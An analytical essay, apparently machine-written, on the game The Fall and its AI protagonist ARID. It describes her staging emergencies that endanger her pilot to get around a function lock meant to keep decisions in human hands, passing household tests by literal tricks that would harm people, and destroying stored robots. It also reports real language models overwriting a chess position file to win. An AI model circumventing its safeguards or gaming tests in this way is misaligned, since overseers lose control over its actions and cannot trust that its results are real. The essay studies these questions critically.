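# ARID in The Fall: A Rule-Bound AI That Breaks Its Protocols to Protect Its Pilot

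## The game, its three directives and the locked suit

*The Fall* is a science fiction video game that Over the Moon, a small studio in Vancouver, released for Windows, Mac and Linux on 30 May 2014. The player controls ARID, the artificial intelligence of a Mark-7 combat suit. The suit has crashed on an unknown planet and its human pilot does not respond, so ARID sets out to carry him to a doctor. She must obey three directives, which repeatedly limit what she can do. A second part followed in 2018, and the studio cancelled the third and last in 2023.

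John Warner did most of the work. He had been a junior artist on *Company of Heroes* at Relic Entertainment and had several failed ventures before he founded the studio in January 2013. Caleb Allard wrote the script and directed the voice actors. A Kickstarter campaign that autumn funded the game. According to PC Gamer's *Be a creepy robot in The Fall*, the campaign had a goal of $17,000 and raised $38,155 (Canadian dollars).

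The game looks like a gloomy side-scrolling platformer full of silhouettes. PCGamesN's reviewer considered it an old-fashioned point-and-click adventure in disguise, and it mostly plays like one. The player searches dark rooms with a torch, picks up whatever looks useful and works out which object to use on which obstacle. The torch is mounted on ARID's gun, and the player can switch from it to a laser sight for short shoot-outs with security robots. The game takes three or four hours to finish.

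Critics liked the story better than the gameplay. The game's average review scores on Metacritic are 76 out of 100 on PC, 72 on Wii U, 79 on PlayStation 4 and 70 on Switch. The games site Giant Bomb gave it the award for Best Story of 2014. Lewis, in *The Fall review*, scored it 9 out of 10 but found the combat half-baked. A player who reviewed it on MobyGames' *The Fall* page in 2019 called the ending excellent but thought it could not make up for the puzzles and combat.

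### The crash and the depot

The game opens with a figure falling through a starry sky. GamingOnLinux's *Episode 1 of The Fall to be released on June 1st* (2014), based on a build from shortly before release, describes the suit coming online in mid-air and raising an antimatter shield around its occupant before the impact drives it deep underground. ARID wakes with no idea where she is or what led to the fall, and her pilot, Colonel Josephs, says nothing.

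ARID cannot check the colonel's condition because the crash damaged the suit's health monitor, so she acts on the assumption that he is badly hurt. Destructoid's *Fallen angel* describes him as in critical condition, while PopMatters' *Attempting to Characterize Artificial Intelligence in 'The Fall'* says he may be wounded or dead. The second description better matches what ARID knows. The broken monitor becomes important at the end, when a medical scan finds nobody in the suit.

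A depot belonging to Domesticon, a company that makes household robots, stands above the cave where ARID lands. *Setting writeup for Reverie Terminal* (lostsymmetry, 2018), a fan's account of the setting, identifies it as warranty and recycling depot number 127 and dates its abandonment to some thirty years before ARID's arrival. Customers sent their malfunctioning robots there for assessment, repair or recycling. Two machines are still running. The Caretaker, an android, judges robots and destroys those it finds faulty, while the Administrator, the mainframe AI, helps ARID as far as its own rules allow. "Faulty" is a formal verdict on a machine that departs from its function, and it leads to repair, reuse or scrapping. This makes the depot dangerous for ARID, who is about to improvise her way past her own protocols.

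Sources expand the acronym ARID differently. Kill Screen's *Falling Down* gives "Armored Robotic Interface Device", while others begin with "Autonomous". Warner himself says "Armoured Robotics Interface Device" in Gamereactor's *We talk to John Warner about The Fall Part 2 Unbound*, which seems preferable. The pronoun "she" follows ARID's female voice and the makers' own usage.

### The three directives

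ARID's operating parameters, in the wording that Nintendojo reproduces, are these:

- Must not misrepresent reality.
- Must be obedient.
- Must protect active pilot.

The directives are short and leave a lot open. The first covers more than false statements, since a gesture or a deliberate silence can also misrepresent something. The second does not specify whom to obey. The pilot is silent and gives no orders, so the only instructions ARID meets in the depot come from other machines and from recorded or simulated people. The third protects only the pilot, and none of the directives covers other humans, other machines or ARID herself.

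The three directives probably don't apply to every robot in the game's world, although PCGamesN describes them that way. During the Kickstarter campaign, Warner told Pure Nintendo that various groups in the game's universe had built AIs with different rules for different purposes, and the Caretaker and the Administrator behave as if they have other instructions. The game's current Steam page lists three different directives for ARID (protect the pilot, find medical aid, do not exceed operational parameters), but that list reads like sales copy, so this report keeps the wording above.

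Two critics disagree about why ARID obeys the third directive. Kill Screen's critic saw a young robotic woman struggling to save her friend. PopMatters' critic, responding to a similar review, called the friendship a projection because ARID has a programmed purpose, rarely uses Colonel Josephs's name and mostly calls him "my pilot". Warner called Josephs her "human friend" in the Pure Nintendo interview, but when asked what drives her to help him, he answered that it was plainly and simply the rules. That answer fits better, at least at the start of the story, when the only reason ARID gives for saving Josephs is that he is her pilot.

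### The function lock

If the wearer becomes incapacitated, ARID's protocols let her take over the suit's limbs and walk it in search of medical help on her own authority. She cannot do the same with the suit's stronger functions. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki that has the clearest account of this restriction, the function lock makes them work only at the human operator's command, for safety reasons. Under the emergency exception, the only one to the lock, ARID may activate a function herself if the pilot's life immediately depends on it.

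In the opening scene, the exception works as its makers must have intended when it allows the use of the antimatter shield. The suit was falling toward the ground and needed the shield at once, the pilot could not give an order, and nobody had created the danger on purpose.

After the crash, the same arrangement works badly because it depends on a pilot who can give permission. Josephs is silent, so ARID has the tools to protect him only when he is about to die. Kill Screen identifies this contradiction as the game's starting point. ARID soon discovers that the exception applies whenever the pilot is in mortal danger, regardless of how he got there. She can therefore put him in danger on purpose, and the first time she does, she gains the suit's camouflage.

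According to MobyGames' description of the game, a function stays on once an emergency has activated it, which makes staging an emergency worthwhile for ARID. If the function locked again as soon as the pilot was safe, she would gain only a few seconds of camouflage. PCGamesN notes that this doubles as the game's upgrade system, and also takes it as a sign of how grudgingly the humans of this world let an AI act alone. If so, they designed their restrictions badly, because ARID can create the emergencies that allow her to act.

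### What "protect" can mean

Whether ARID breaks the third directive when she does this depends on how one reads the directive. In a July 2015 post on the PlayStation blog, Warner asked what happens if ARID, who must protect her pilot, needs to endanger him briefly to make progress.

The directive to protect the pilot can be read as a limit or as an aim. If it is a limit, ARID may never endanger the pilot, whatever good might come of it, and she has failed within the first few minutes, as PCGamesN observes. If it is an aim, ARID must do whatever best secures the pilot's survival. Taking a short risk to reach a doctor would then not breach the directive, and refusing the risk might.

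The limit is hard to accept if it is read strictly. Hauling an injured man through a cave full of hostile machines endangers him, but so does leaving him where he lies, and a rule against every act that adds to his danger would require ARID to stand still while he died. Her protocols send her to find help, so whoever wrote them had already accepted some risk to the pilot. A defender of the limit can argue for a narrower version, in which ARID may take him past dangers she finds but may not create new ones. That version is workable and still prohibits the staged emergency.

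The aim, by contrast, permits too much. If only survival counts, ARID may take any risk with the pilot that she calculates will improve his chances of survival, and she is calculating with a broken health monitor. GameSkinny's *Review Tumbling in for The Fall* combines the two readings, saying that her protocols have her do everything possible to save the pilot without putting him in unnecessary danger. Most people would probably want some such mixture, but it leaves open who decides what danger is necessary, and in the game ARID always decides.

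An older distinction also applies here, between what a rule's wording requires (its letter) and what its makers wanted from it (its spirit). Kill Screen describes the game as a long series of small subversions in which ARID meets the letter of a requirement and ignores its spirit. The personal blog *A Long Climb Back Up* (2025) describes the tests she takes in the depot in much the same way.

The staged emergency shows that the two distinctions do not line up neatly. It satisfies the letter of the emergency exception, because the pilot's life does depend on the function at that moment, but it defeats the spirit, because the lock was meant to keep that decision in human hands. One could argue the reverse for the third directive, since endangering the pilot violates the plain wording of "protect" but serves the makers' aim of keeping him alive. The makers wanted both human control and the pilot's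 survival, and presumably never imagined having to choose between them.

### Asimov's laws and the question of rank

Nearly everyone who writes about the game mentions Isaac Asimov, whose Three Laws of Robotics first appeared in full in the 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

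ARID's directives protect only her pilot, while Asimov's First Law protects every human being. She has no law of self-preservation, and TV Tropes remarks that she resists deactivation only because it would put the pilot at risk. Unlike ARID's directives, Asimov's laws include no separate rule against deception. The wording also differs in a way that affects the two readings of "protect". The First Law separately states a limit (do not injure) and a duty to prevent harm (do not stand by), while ARID's third directive uses the single verb "protect" to cover both.

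The larger difference is that Asimov's laws state their own order of precedence. An earlier version of ARID's rules did something similar. In the Pure Nintendo interview, Warner said those rules required her to assist and protect her pilot and follow his or her orders, not to harm a human being unless ordered, and never to misrepresent reality unless ordered. He explained that orders took precedence because ARID was a military AI. The finished game drops the ban on harming humans and the "unless ordered" clauses.

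The released wording does not rank the three directives. Nintendojo numbers them with honesty first and the pilot last, and TV Tropes lists them in the reverse order, but neither treats the order as a ranking. When the Caretaker later accuses ARID of having endangered her pilot, she refuses to deny it, even though she loses the direct route to the medical room by admitting it. Protecting the pilot therefore does not override honesty. This fits equally well with honesty ranking first or with all three directives being equally binding.

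If the directives do have equal rank, that explains much of ARID's behaviour. When two of Asimov's laws conflict, a robot follows the higher-ranked one. ARID has no ranking to apply, so she must find an act that satisfies all three directives or a reading of one of them that removes the conflict. Both amount to looking for loopholes. TV Tropes compares her to robots that follow a "Zeroth Law", which Asimov later placed above the First Law and which puts humanity as a whole ahead of any individual. The likeness is loose, because ARID endangers her pilot to try to save him, not to serve a higher beneficiary.

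### What Warner was after

In *The Fall Interview with Over the Moon Games*, Miller and Ronaghan (2014) asked Warner whether he had always intended to explore the Three Laws, and he answered, "Not at all, actually." He said that journalists read the laws into the project when he first approached them about the Kickstarter. He added that once the team saw people latching on to the idea, it gave the laws slightly more emphasis to make the game more approachable. A year later he told Carle (2015), in *Telling Stories*, that Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke had not been a large direct inspiration.

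This doesn't quite fit the record from 2013. On 13 September, within days of the campaign's start, Munger (2013), in *The Fall*, already described the story as particularly influenced by Asimov. In the Pure Nintendo interview, Warner said that Asimov had inspired ARID's rules. The interviewer had asked because "The Laws of Robotics" came up in the game's video footage. The accounts are consistent if the change came very early, or if Warner was later describing where his interest began and in 2013 where the wording came from. Either way, the laws seem to have been a means of addressing something else.

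Warner told Miller and Ronaghan that he was drawn to the idea of an AI breaking out of its limits because he was interested in people doing the same in their own lives. He called a robot "sort of the perfect symbol for rigidity". He and Allard wanted to show a mind that has to think again when its assumptions about the world collapse. The process is easier to see in a machine because it starts out much more rigid than a person.

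The puzzles were meant to put the player through a version of this. In *An experiment in narrative design*, Warner (2014) complains that in many games the story is about one thing while the player spends most of the time doing another, usually shooting. In *The Fall*, he therefore gave players limitations that are incomplete, unfair, unreasonable or don't account for what they can do, so that they have to find a loophole or break the rule. He then used the story to comment on what they had just done.

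This is a clever way to join play to plot, and the award suggests that it worked. It also favours the view that ARID is right to break the rules. Warner describes the central conflict as one with redundant, unnecessary protocol, and breaking a rule that was designed to be unreasonable will look better than following it. The player also cannot try following it. Kill Screen's critic complained that each puzzle has a single solution, and ARID needs the camouflage to enter the depot, so a player who refuses to endanger the pilot cannot get her inside.

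## Endangering the pilot in order to save him

ARID gains control of at least three locked functions during the game: camouflage, networking and semi-automatic fire. The emergency exception covers all three, because the pilot's life is in danger each time. But the dangers have different causes, and whether ARID has done anything wrong depends largely on the cause.

### Three emergencies

ARID first needs camouflage to slip past a sentry gun. The blog review *About Face* (2014) notes that the player has to try to get ARID killed, the opposite of what most games ask for. She takes damage until her programming registers a threat to the pilot's life. According to Destructoid, she creates this threat by turning a harmless security door into a death trap.

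Inside the depot, the Caretaker captures and evaluates ARID. She has to prove that she is serving her function, but she can't because her pilot doesn't respond. The Caretaker finds her faulty and starts to erase her with an electromagnetic field so that it can "de-purpose" the suit, the machines' word for killing. Without ARID, Josephs would be lying in a suit that nobody was steering. The exception therefore gives her the suit's networking functions, which she uses to disable the Caretaker and escape.

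ARID did not stage this emergency, so it resembles the opening scene, where she used the antimatter shield. Unusually, the field threatened ARID directly and the pilot only through her, so an exception written for his benefit also saved her. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Wot I Think* describes the line between a machine's duty and its self-interest as a theme of the game's better puzzles. Here an observer could not tell the two apart, since ARID would have done the same thing for either reason.

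Semi-automatic fire probably comes much later. Push Square mentions a late ability that makes the fighting far easier, and Destructoid mentions a gun upgrade that makes headshots easy. Horvath, in *From a Great Height*, explains that ARID can get semi-automatic fire only by going too close to a powerful, explosive sentry robot. ARID approaches the sentry because she needs the danger to get the ability, though she didn't build it and a suit crossing hostile ground might have to pass one anyway.

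This is a problem for the narrower version of the limit, under which ARID may take the pilot past dangers she finds but may not create new ones. That rule clearly forbids the rigged door and clearly allows the escape from the Caretaker. ARID didn't create the danger from the sentry, but she sought it out for its own sake. To forbid this, a defender of the limit has to consider her purpose as well as who made the danger.

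Her purpose also makes the staged emergencies different from an ordinary risky rescue. A medic who carries a wounded soldier across open ground accepts the danger to reach a hospital, but would prefer that nobody fired. ARID needs the door to be deadly, because her plan would fail if it were harmless.

### Why the lock fails

The designers of the function lock needed a way for the suit to recognise that the human couldn't act, and they chose mortal danger to the pilot as the sign. That sign is reliable only if ARID can't control it, but she steers the suit and can therefore put him in danger herself.

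An obvious repair, excluding any danger that ARID has caused, would let the pilot die if she accidentally walked into a sentry gun's line of fire, because the camouflage would stay off. Excluding only deliberate dangers would be better, but the lock would then have to detect her intentions, and it would still withhold the camouflage from a man who really was under fire. Criminal law can deny a plea of self-defence to someone who provoked a fight as an excuse for violence because the penalty falls on that person, whereas the pilot would bear the penalty for what ARID did.

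A less restrictive fix would be to lock each function again once the danger has passed, which would still allow every genuine rescue. But if ARID staged the emergency right beside the sentry gun, a few seconds of invisibility might still be enough to get past it.

The first directive, which forbids ARID to misrepresent reality, makes matters worse. The safest way for her to open the lock would be to report falsely that the pilot was about to die, which would give her the camouflage without exposing him to danger. Presumably the directive rules this out. If so, it gives her a reason to make the danger real, and the pilot is less safe than he would be if she could lie.

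### The risk in numbers

In the view of PCGamesN's reviewer, staging an emergency that endangers the pilot makes ARID faulty and fit only for reformatting by the strict logic of her directives, but it also brings him closer to the treatment that may save him. The calculation below shows when the benefit outweighs the risk, using invented figures because the game gives none.

Let *a* be the pilot's chance of survival if ARID does without the function. Let *q* be the chance that the staged danger kills him, and *b* his chance of survival with the function if he lives through the danger. Staging the emergency gives him an overall chance of (1 − *q*) × *b*, so it helps him when

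(1 − *q*) × *b* > *a*.

Suppose the pilot has a 5% chance of survival if ARID does nothing (*a* = 0.05), her action has a 20% chance of killing him (*q* = 0.2), and he has a 50% chance of survival if it doesn't (*b* = 0.5). Acting then raises his overall chance of survival from 5% to 40% (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4).

Rearranging the formula shows that staging helps whenever *q* is less than 1 − *a*/*b*, which is 0.9 with these figures. Even a trap with an 80% chance of killing him would double his chance of survival, from 5% to 10%. If ARID had to put him through ten separate dangers, each with a 20% risk of death, to reach the same 50% chance at the end, he would still be slightly more likely to survive than if she had done nothing.

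This calculation justifies what ARID did, and may even require it, if the third directive is an aim. But if the directive is a limit, ARID may not set a trap for her pilot, whether the trap raises his chances to 40% or to 99%.

There is a good argument for the limit, even if it sounds stubborn, because ARID can't measure any of the three quantities. Josephs might be stable, and if *a* were 0.45, the same trap would lower his chance of survival to 40%. He might also be dead already, in which case no trap could help him. The value of *q* depends on how much more damage the suit can take, and *b* depends on a doctor she hasn't found in a building she doesn't know.

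Her ignorance matters less if she is right that there is no other way forward and that he will die without treatment. In that case *a* is close to zero and almost any survivable trap passes the test, so she doesn't need exact values. The weak point is her judgment that there is no other way. Players can confirm it because the puzzle has only one solution, but ARID can't, and a machine that wants a function unlocked is badly placed to decide whether it has tried everything else. This is a good reason to leave such decisions to a human.

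ARID could reply that Josephs would have agreed. Surgeons perform dangerous operations with the patient's consent, and in an emergency doctors treat unconscious patients assuming they would want it. Most people would prefer a 40% chance of survival to a 5% chance. But Josephs's suit came with a lock that reserved these decisions for its human operator, which is some evidence of what he or his superiors wanted. Whether the rigged door was defensible or reckless seems to depend on how thoroughly ARID searched for an alternative first.

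One current proposal for real AI systems with conflicting instructions is that they stop and ask. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, had a language model recall decisions by machines in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and write 9,056 questions about what the machine should do. People then judged 264 possible answers to 51 of the questions. One question concerned an AI built to optimise paperclip production that could convert everything, including humans, into paperclips. The judges approved of halting all operations and asking its creators for clarification, but they also approved of questioning its core programming, even if that meant departing from its original directive. The decisions in the original stories agreed with human judgment only 21.2% of the time, against 79.4% for a language model and 95.8% for one that also had a list of rules derived from the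 stories. The method for compiling such lists includes ranking the rules by importance, which nobody did for ARID's directives. Neither asking for clarification nor a ranking would help her much at the sentry gun. She has no human to ask, and the pilot might die if she halted until she found one. A ranking would settle a conflict between two directives, but she is struggling with what one of them means.

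### Friend or function

These risks also bear on the dispute over whether ARID is saving a friend or only serving a function. The critic in Kill Screen's unsigned review, *A robot breaks its rules in The Fall*, thinks ARID starts to become a friend when she discovers she can create emergencies. The review probably dates from 4 August 2014. OpenCritic's *The Fall Reviews* has an entry with that date and a score of 76 out of 100 that quotes a sentence identical to one in the review, though the entry doesn't name the outlet.

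Eric Swain rejects the friendship in an essay PopMatters published on 11 August 2015. Swain was answering a review read late the previous year but didn't identify it, so it may not have been Kill Screen's. Swain writes that ARID has "no concept of friendship, only utility". In a follow-up for PopMatters on 8 September, *How Artificial Intelligence Views Humans in ‘The Fall’*, Swain added that humans seem almost a means to an end for her. ARID talks about herself, saying that she must save her pilot and that she must complete her mission.

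Destructoid's reviewer thought that ARID's determination looks like programming at first, and that genuine emotion breaks through as Josephs nears death. Push Square's reviewer also noticed more emotion as ARID grows desperate. Players can hear the change, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The health monitor is broken, so nobody knows whether Josephs is getting worse. ARID may believe he is, and a machine built to protect a pilot would probably sound much like a worried friend if it feared it was failing.

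An early encounter with a second combat suit, whose pilot is dead, is better evidence. ARID tells the suit's AI that she intends to deactivate it, and PCGamesN's reviewer was struck by how readily it agrees. According to TV Tropes, she wants its battery, and both machines believe an AI without a living pilot has no purpose. The other AI treats its pilot's death as the end of a job. This supports Swain's reading, at least for the start of the story, when ARID judges a machine like herself entirely by its function.

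The critics agree more about what happens to ARID later. Swain also thinks that she becomes a self-conscious being, and that she does so by embracing contradictions while still pursuing her programmed mission. One example is putting the pilot in harm's way to save his life. This example is weak because, given ARID's aim of protecting the pilot, endangering him to save him is no more contradictory than surgery. It requires only that she can compare two risks.

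ARID's motive doesn't change the pilot's odds of survival, so it has little bearing on whether rigging the door was justified. But it could affect what would stop her. A friend would have a reason to give up the plan on learning that Josephs would have refused the risk, while a machine that cared only about keeping its pilot alive would have no reason to stop unless he made his refusal an order.

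### The confession

After escaping the Caretaker, ARID contacts the Administrator through an intercom terminal, and it tries to let her through to a medical room on an upper level. The Caretaker then appears and accuses her of violating her primary protocols by deliberately putting her pilot at risk to gain the camouflage. ARID must not misrepresent reality, so she admits what she did, and the depot classes her as faulty for the second time.

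The accusation is accurate. *About Face* describes ARID's offence as breaking one directive to enforce another, but the third directive counts both for and against her, because she endangered the pilot in order to protect him. The Caretaker treats that directive as a limit, which leaves her no defence. If it had treated the directive as an aim, it would have had to ask whether the risk was worth taking. That question is much harder for a machine that sorts other machines into working and faulty.

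Horvath judges her more harshly than most critics. He calls the staged emergency a "paradoxical loophole" that strains all three directives to breaking point, and compares ARID with Clamence, the lawyer in Albert Camus's novel *The Fall*, whose good works turn out to be a sham when he won't risk himself to save a drowning woman. Horvath grants that ARID genuinely wants to save a life at first, but considers her transformation no less hypocritical. The charge doesn't fit her yet. A hypocrite hides the gap between professed standards and conduct, whereas ARID still follows the directive on honesty and admits to hers, even though a lie might have taken her straight to the medical room.

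The ban on deception is the only safeguard that has worked. The function lock didn't stop ARID from staging the emergency, but the ban made her confess to it afterwards. Unfortunately for her, she confessed to a judge that destroys faulty machines. A more forgiving judge might have taken the confession as a reason to trust her with the next decision. In the depot, honesty has lost her the direct route to a doctor, and she has good reason to see it as another obstacle to saving her pilot.

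The Administrator proposes reclassifying ARID to avoid the death sentence. The Caretaker resists at first. According to PopMatters, it projects a human appearance over its body when ARID and the Administrator challenge its authority, and drops the disguise once it accepts that repurposing is a valid alternative that it must try first. The depot repurposes household robots, so ARID, a military AI with what she believes is a dying man inside her, now has to qualify for domestic service.

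## Passing household tests by the letter and destroying the stored robots

The reclassification works because the depot judges every machine by its function. A combat suit is faulty if it endangers its pilot, but that standard doesn't apply to a household robot, which has no pilot. Nobody has to decide whether ARID was right to risk the colonel's life, and she can now clear herself by passing household tests such as cooking dinner.

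The Administrator runs the tests but can't simply let ARID pass. TV Tropes calls it a rules lawyer. The Administrator has survived beside the Caretaker for decades by never technically breaking a rule, because a breach would give the Caretaker grounds to destroy it. It is allowed to give advice, though, and ARID relies on its hints.

The tests date from the depot's working days. According to lostsymmetry, malfunctioning droids had to pass them to earn a second chance, and the tasks ranged from cleaning and decorating to putting up with abuse from drunken humans. Having opinions or using a human name was enough to send a droid for reprocessing. ARID uses methods that would horrify a customer to pass every test but the last, which requires deception.

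### Four tests

The training centre imitates a 1950s home, with a street and a playground, and flat cutouts stand in for the humans. The centre has been falling apart for thirty years. *A Long Climb Back Up* describes it as basically impossible to pass any of the tests as intended.

In one test, a cutout father demands a nutritious and delicious meal for his son. A household robot would cook one, but according to TV Tropes, ARID puts a dead person's head on the plate. The wiki's joking explanation is that a head must have enough protein. This may be close to why ARID passes, since the head is nutritious and the cutout son can't judge the taste.

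ARID also has to quiet a crying baby. According to *A Long Climb Back Up*, a monitor explains that the approved method is a lullaby, which she can't perform. The Administrator wonders aloud how a combat suit would quiet a child. The blogger took this as a hint to smother the baby with a plastic shoe cover, which the game doesn't allow, but found the real answer just as dark. According to TV Tropes, ARID vacuums up the baby with a broken "destructo tube", which meets the instruction because the crying stops.

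ARID must escort the old woman across the road, but the track that should carry her cutout is damaged, according to GameSkinny. ARID arranges for a wooden car to run her over. The cars are too slow at first, so ARID has to replace a weak battery on the floor below with a stronger one, as a player describes in a 2021 Backloggd review. ARID then carries the old woman the rest of the way, according to TV Tropes. ARID passes the test because the old woman has reached the other side with its help.

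In the playground, ARID has to push a child on a roundabout so that he has fun, but the roundabout has rusted in place. According to the review site Diehard GameFan, ARID ties a wire around the base and attaches it to a motor, which spins the roundabout so hard that the wooden child goes flying. TV Tropes gives the automated verdict as "The child is satisfied," and the Diehard GameFan reviewer cheerfully notes that the solution still counts.

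All four tests seem to check only a result: food on a plate, silence, an old woman on the far side of a road, a roundabout that turns. None checks whether the person was harmed. This probably mattered little while the centre was in good repair. A robot with a stocked kitchen, a lullaby and a working track had no reason to try anything worse, so a quiet baby was a fair sign of a contented one. In the ruins the gentle methods no longer work, so silence is no longer a good sign that the baby is content.

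The depot presumably set these tests to keep dangerous machines out of people's homes. ARID passes them with acts that would maim or kill two children and an old woman. A robot that honestly reported finding no food would presumably fail.

AI researchers use the term specification gaming when a system meets the stated measure of success without doing what its makers meant. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them, and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, overwrote the file that stored the position so that the engine was losing, and it resigned. The models had technically won as instructed, much as ARID has satisfied the child. Neither could realistically succeed in the intended way,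 since the models couldn't outplay Stockfish and ARID can't sing. But the models could have played honestly and lost without being harmed, whereas ARID faces destruction and believes that her pilot would die with her.

### Adapting or lying

It is harder to say whether these passes break the directive on honesty. In *A Long Climb Back Up*, the blogger reports that ARID calls her methods adaptation in the face of obstacles, while the Caretaker calls them lying. ARID has the better case on each test taken alone. The baby really is quiet, and she doesn't hide her method from the Administrator, which runs the tests. But together the passes falsely imply that she would be safe in a home, and the Caretaker has a point because conduct can mislead as well as words.

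Still, a false certificate could hurt only a household that took ARID in, and that won't happen because the depot has shipped nothing for thirty years. She wants the passes only to reach a doctor. This cheating is easier to excuse than the rigged door, which could have killed the man she was trying to save.

The Caretaker is also badly placed to complain, because it reads "efficient" as literally as ARID reads "quiet", but its victims were real people. Its job was to keep the depot working efficiently. According to TV Tropes, it considers the ruin an improvement because the depot now pays no wages and, since it makes no robots, produces no defective ones. The Caretaker applied its idea of a fault just as literally to the staff. PopMatters gives the example of a janitor who won't go near alien fungus to clear the air ducts. The Caretaker would judge him faulty and cut him open to look for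 the problem.

### The pumps

To get past the last test, ARID has to reach the Administrator's control panel in the laboratories below, but water blocks the lower levels. Pumps could clear it, but their generators need a surge of power to start. The only source is a bay of robots that the depot repaired and approved, which have been waiting for shipment since the staff left. Swain, in PopMatters, puts their number in the tens of thousands. If ARID draws on their combined power, the pumps will start and the robots will burn out.

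The Administrator treats this as a moral choice. It asks ARID whether the robots' lives are worth sacrificing for one human pilot and calls the plan genocide, but ARID presses the button.

Destroying the stored robots violates none of ARID's directives. She deceives nobody, disobeys no order and exposes the pilot to no new danger, so she complies with the third directive whether it is a limit or an aim. The destruction has more victims than any other act in the game, yet it is one of the few important things she does without bending a rule.

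Destroying the stored robots fits less well with ARID's earlier reasoning. When she shut down the other combat suit for its battery, both machines agreed that an AI without a living pilot had no purpose. The stored robots still have a purpose because, as TV Tropes notes, they could do their jobs if they ever got off the planet. They also work by the depot's standards, since they presumably passed the household tests properly, whereas ARID used a severed head and a motor to pass hers.

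In *Falling Down*, Kill Screen's critic at first refused to press the button. The game had so many loopholes that another way seemed likely, so the critic searched the area for a few minutes. The critic found nothing and finally pressed it, because the job was to get Colonel Josephs to safety. Swain pressed it immediately, reasoning that robots aren't human and that these would otherwise have rusted in storage forever. Swain also thought the Administrator's grave tone seemed unearned.

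Swain later questioned this in the essay about the scene. People sort others into "us" and "them", and do things to "them" that they would never do to their own kind. Swain had put the robots among "them" without noticing. A human player may have some excuse for feeling no kinship with machines, but Swain asks what excuse ARID has, since she is a machine herself.

Both players ended up doing the same thing, but looking for an alternative was still worthwhile. If the robots matter at all, the main excuse for destroying them is that nothing else would have worked, and only someone who has looked for another way can honestly say that. According to Swain, ARID gives the robots no thought.

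Swain offers some reasons to give the robots less weight, namely that they have no individual minds and that people can copy them endlessly or bring them back online. The last reason can't apply to robots that have burnt out. The claim about minds is more plausible, and the depot's screening lends it some support, since droids with opinions went for reprocessing. But the screening could only catch opinions that a droid revealed, so one that hid its opinions might be in that bay with the rest. The Administrator, another machine in Domesticon's service, developed a personality despite rules meant to prevent it.

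### Why doubt about the pilot matters more here

At the rigged door, Josephs alone faced the danger and stood to benefit. If the suit held no living pilot, the trap could neither save nor kill anyone. At the pumps, the robots are certain to be destroyed, but the plan helps someone only if a living pilot is inside the suit. Because the robots gain nothing from the plan, ARID can't defend it as a surgeon defends a risky operation that the patient would have wanted.

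Let *p* be the chance that there is a living pilot in the suit. The staged emergency was worthwhile if it raised his chance of survival. To allow for doubt that he is alive, we multiply his chances with and without the emergency by *p*. A small *p* narrows the gap between them, so the choice matters less, but it doesn't change which chance is larger.

For the pumps, let *d* be the amount by which draining the water raises a living pilot's chance of survival. Let *N* be the number of robots and *v* the value of one robot as a fraction of a human life. Pressing the button does more good than harm when

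*p* × *d* > *N* × *v*.

Here *p* affects only the benefit, because the robots burn out even if nobody is in the suit. Suppose there are 20,000 robots and draining the water raises the pilot's chances by 40 percentage points (both figures are invented). If ARID were certain that he was alive, she could justify pressing the button as long as a robot was worth less than one fifty-thousandth of a human life. If she thought there was a one in ten chance that he was alive, a robot would have to be worth less than one five-hundred-thousandth.

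This calculation matters only if robots might have moral value. In that case, it depends on whether Josephs is alive, which ARID can't find out in time. The scanner she needs is in the medical room, which she can't reach until she has drained the water and dealt with the last test.

TV Tropes lists the scene as a senseless sacrifice because ARID turns out to have no pilot, but she learns this only afterwards. A fairer criticism is that she already knew her monitor was broken, yet treated a guess as a certainty when acting on it would destroy tens of thousands of other robots.

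### One solution per puzzle

The button also prompted Kill Screen's complaint that each puzzle has a single solution. The critic wrote, "ARID, perhaps, could subvert her programming, but I couldn't subvert the game's."

The most exasperating example comes from Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer, who loved the game but often swore at it. Slugs that can't bear light block the way, and ARID needs a wire to repair a generator and turn the lights back on. She is carrying a wirecutter, and a cable dangles a few steps from the generator, but the game won't let her touch it. Instead she has to shoot out a ceiling tile so that a corpse falls through, take a gold coin from its pocket, carry the coin a long way to a workbench and hammer it into a wire. In another puzzle she has to shower in puréed fish guts to keep a predatory fish away, when she could have just carried the dead fish with her.

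The household tests have the same problem. GameSkinny's reviewer wanted to pull the old woman off her base and pick her up, and ARID does something close to that after the car hits her. Destructoid found that most of the item puzzles take place in the training centre and consist of using one item on another, though the jokes and atmosphere made up for some of the frustration.

PCGamesN's reviewer did not mind, and thought that the puzzles follow a reasonably predictable logic and that players who get stuck will blame themselves. The reviewer once gave up and looked for help on a forum, but the answer was one they had thought of an hour before. They had missed the necessary object in the dark.

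Rock Paper Shotgun also defends the restrictions. Players usually resent a hero who refuses to do the obvious thing, but ARID's programming can explain why she refuses. She can't tell a lie to pass a ridiculous test, or take the hand off a corpse to open a fingerprint scanner. TV Tropes mentions a milder case, in which she won't collect some blood until she has a reason to want it. The player is then stuck for the same reason as ARID, which suits a game about rules. This defence doesn't cover the cable, because none of her directives forbids her to cut it. A machine that would stage an attack on itself to save its pilot would surely have cut it at once.

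Warner told Carle he hoped that looking for loopholes would open players up to the story's themes. That can work only if players are looking for loopholes when they solve the puzzles. The Backloggd reviewer liked the idea of the old-woman puzzle but guessed that 90% of players would change the battery before they learned that the cars were too slow, and so would solve the puzzle without seeing the problem. The game checks that the right battery is in the right place, much as the depot checks that the baby is quiet, and players can pass by trying every item on every object.

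The objection is therefore strong against the coin and the wire, strongest at the pumps, and weaker against most of the household tests, where the one accepted answer is at least a good joke about the instruction. Perhaps the lack of a choice is meant to put players in ARID's position, but she never wanted another way. The critic who looked for one was doing what Warner hoped players would do, but the game didn't offer one.

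## How ARID loses her directives and finds no pilot

The Caretaker and the Administrator had operated under their rules for thirty years before ARID arrived. The Caretaker applies its rules to everything it meets, while the Administrator looks for leeway in them. Their stand-off ends while ARID is trying to get past the last household test, and she loses her first directive soon afterwards.

### The Caretaker and the Administrator

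According to lostsymmetry, the Caretaker was a refurbished droid that Domesticon put to work on evaluations and efficiency. When employees began to complain and avoid their tasks, the Caretaker classified them as faulty and secretly killed them until the company evacuated the survivors. TV Tropes adds that it hung faulty robots on maintenance frames, built wooden crosses when the frames ran out, and then hung people up as well.

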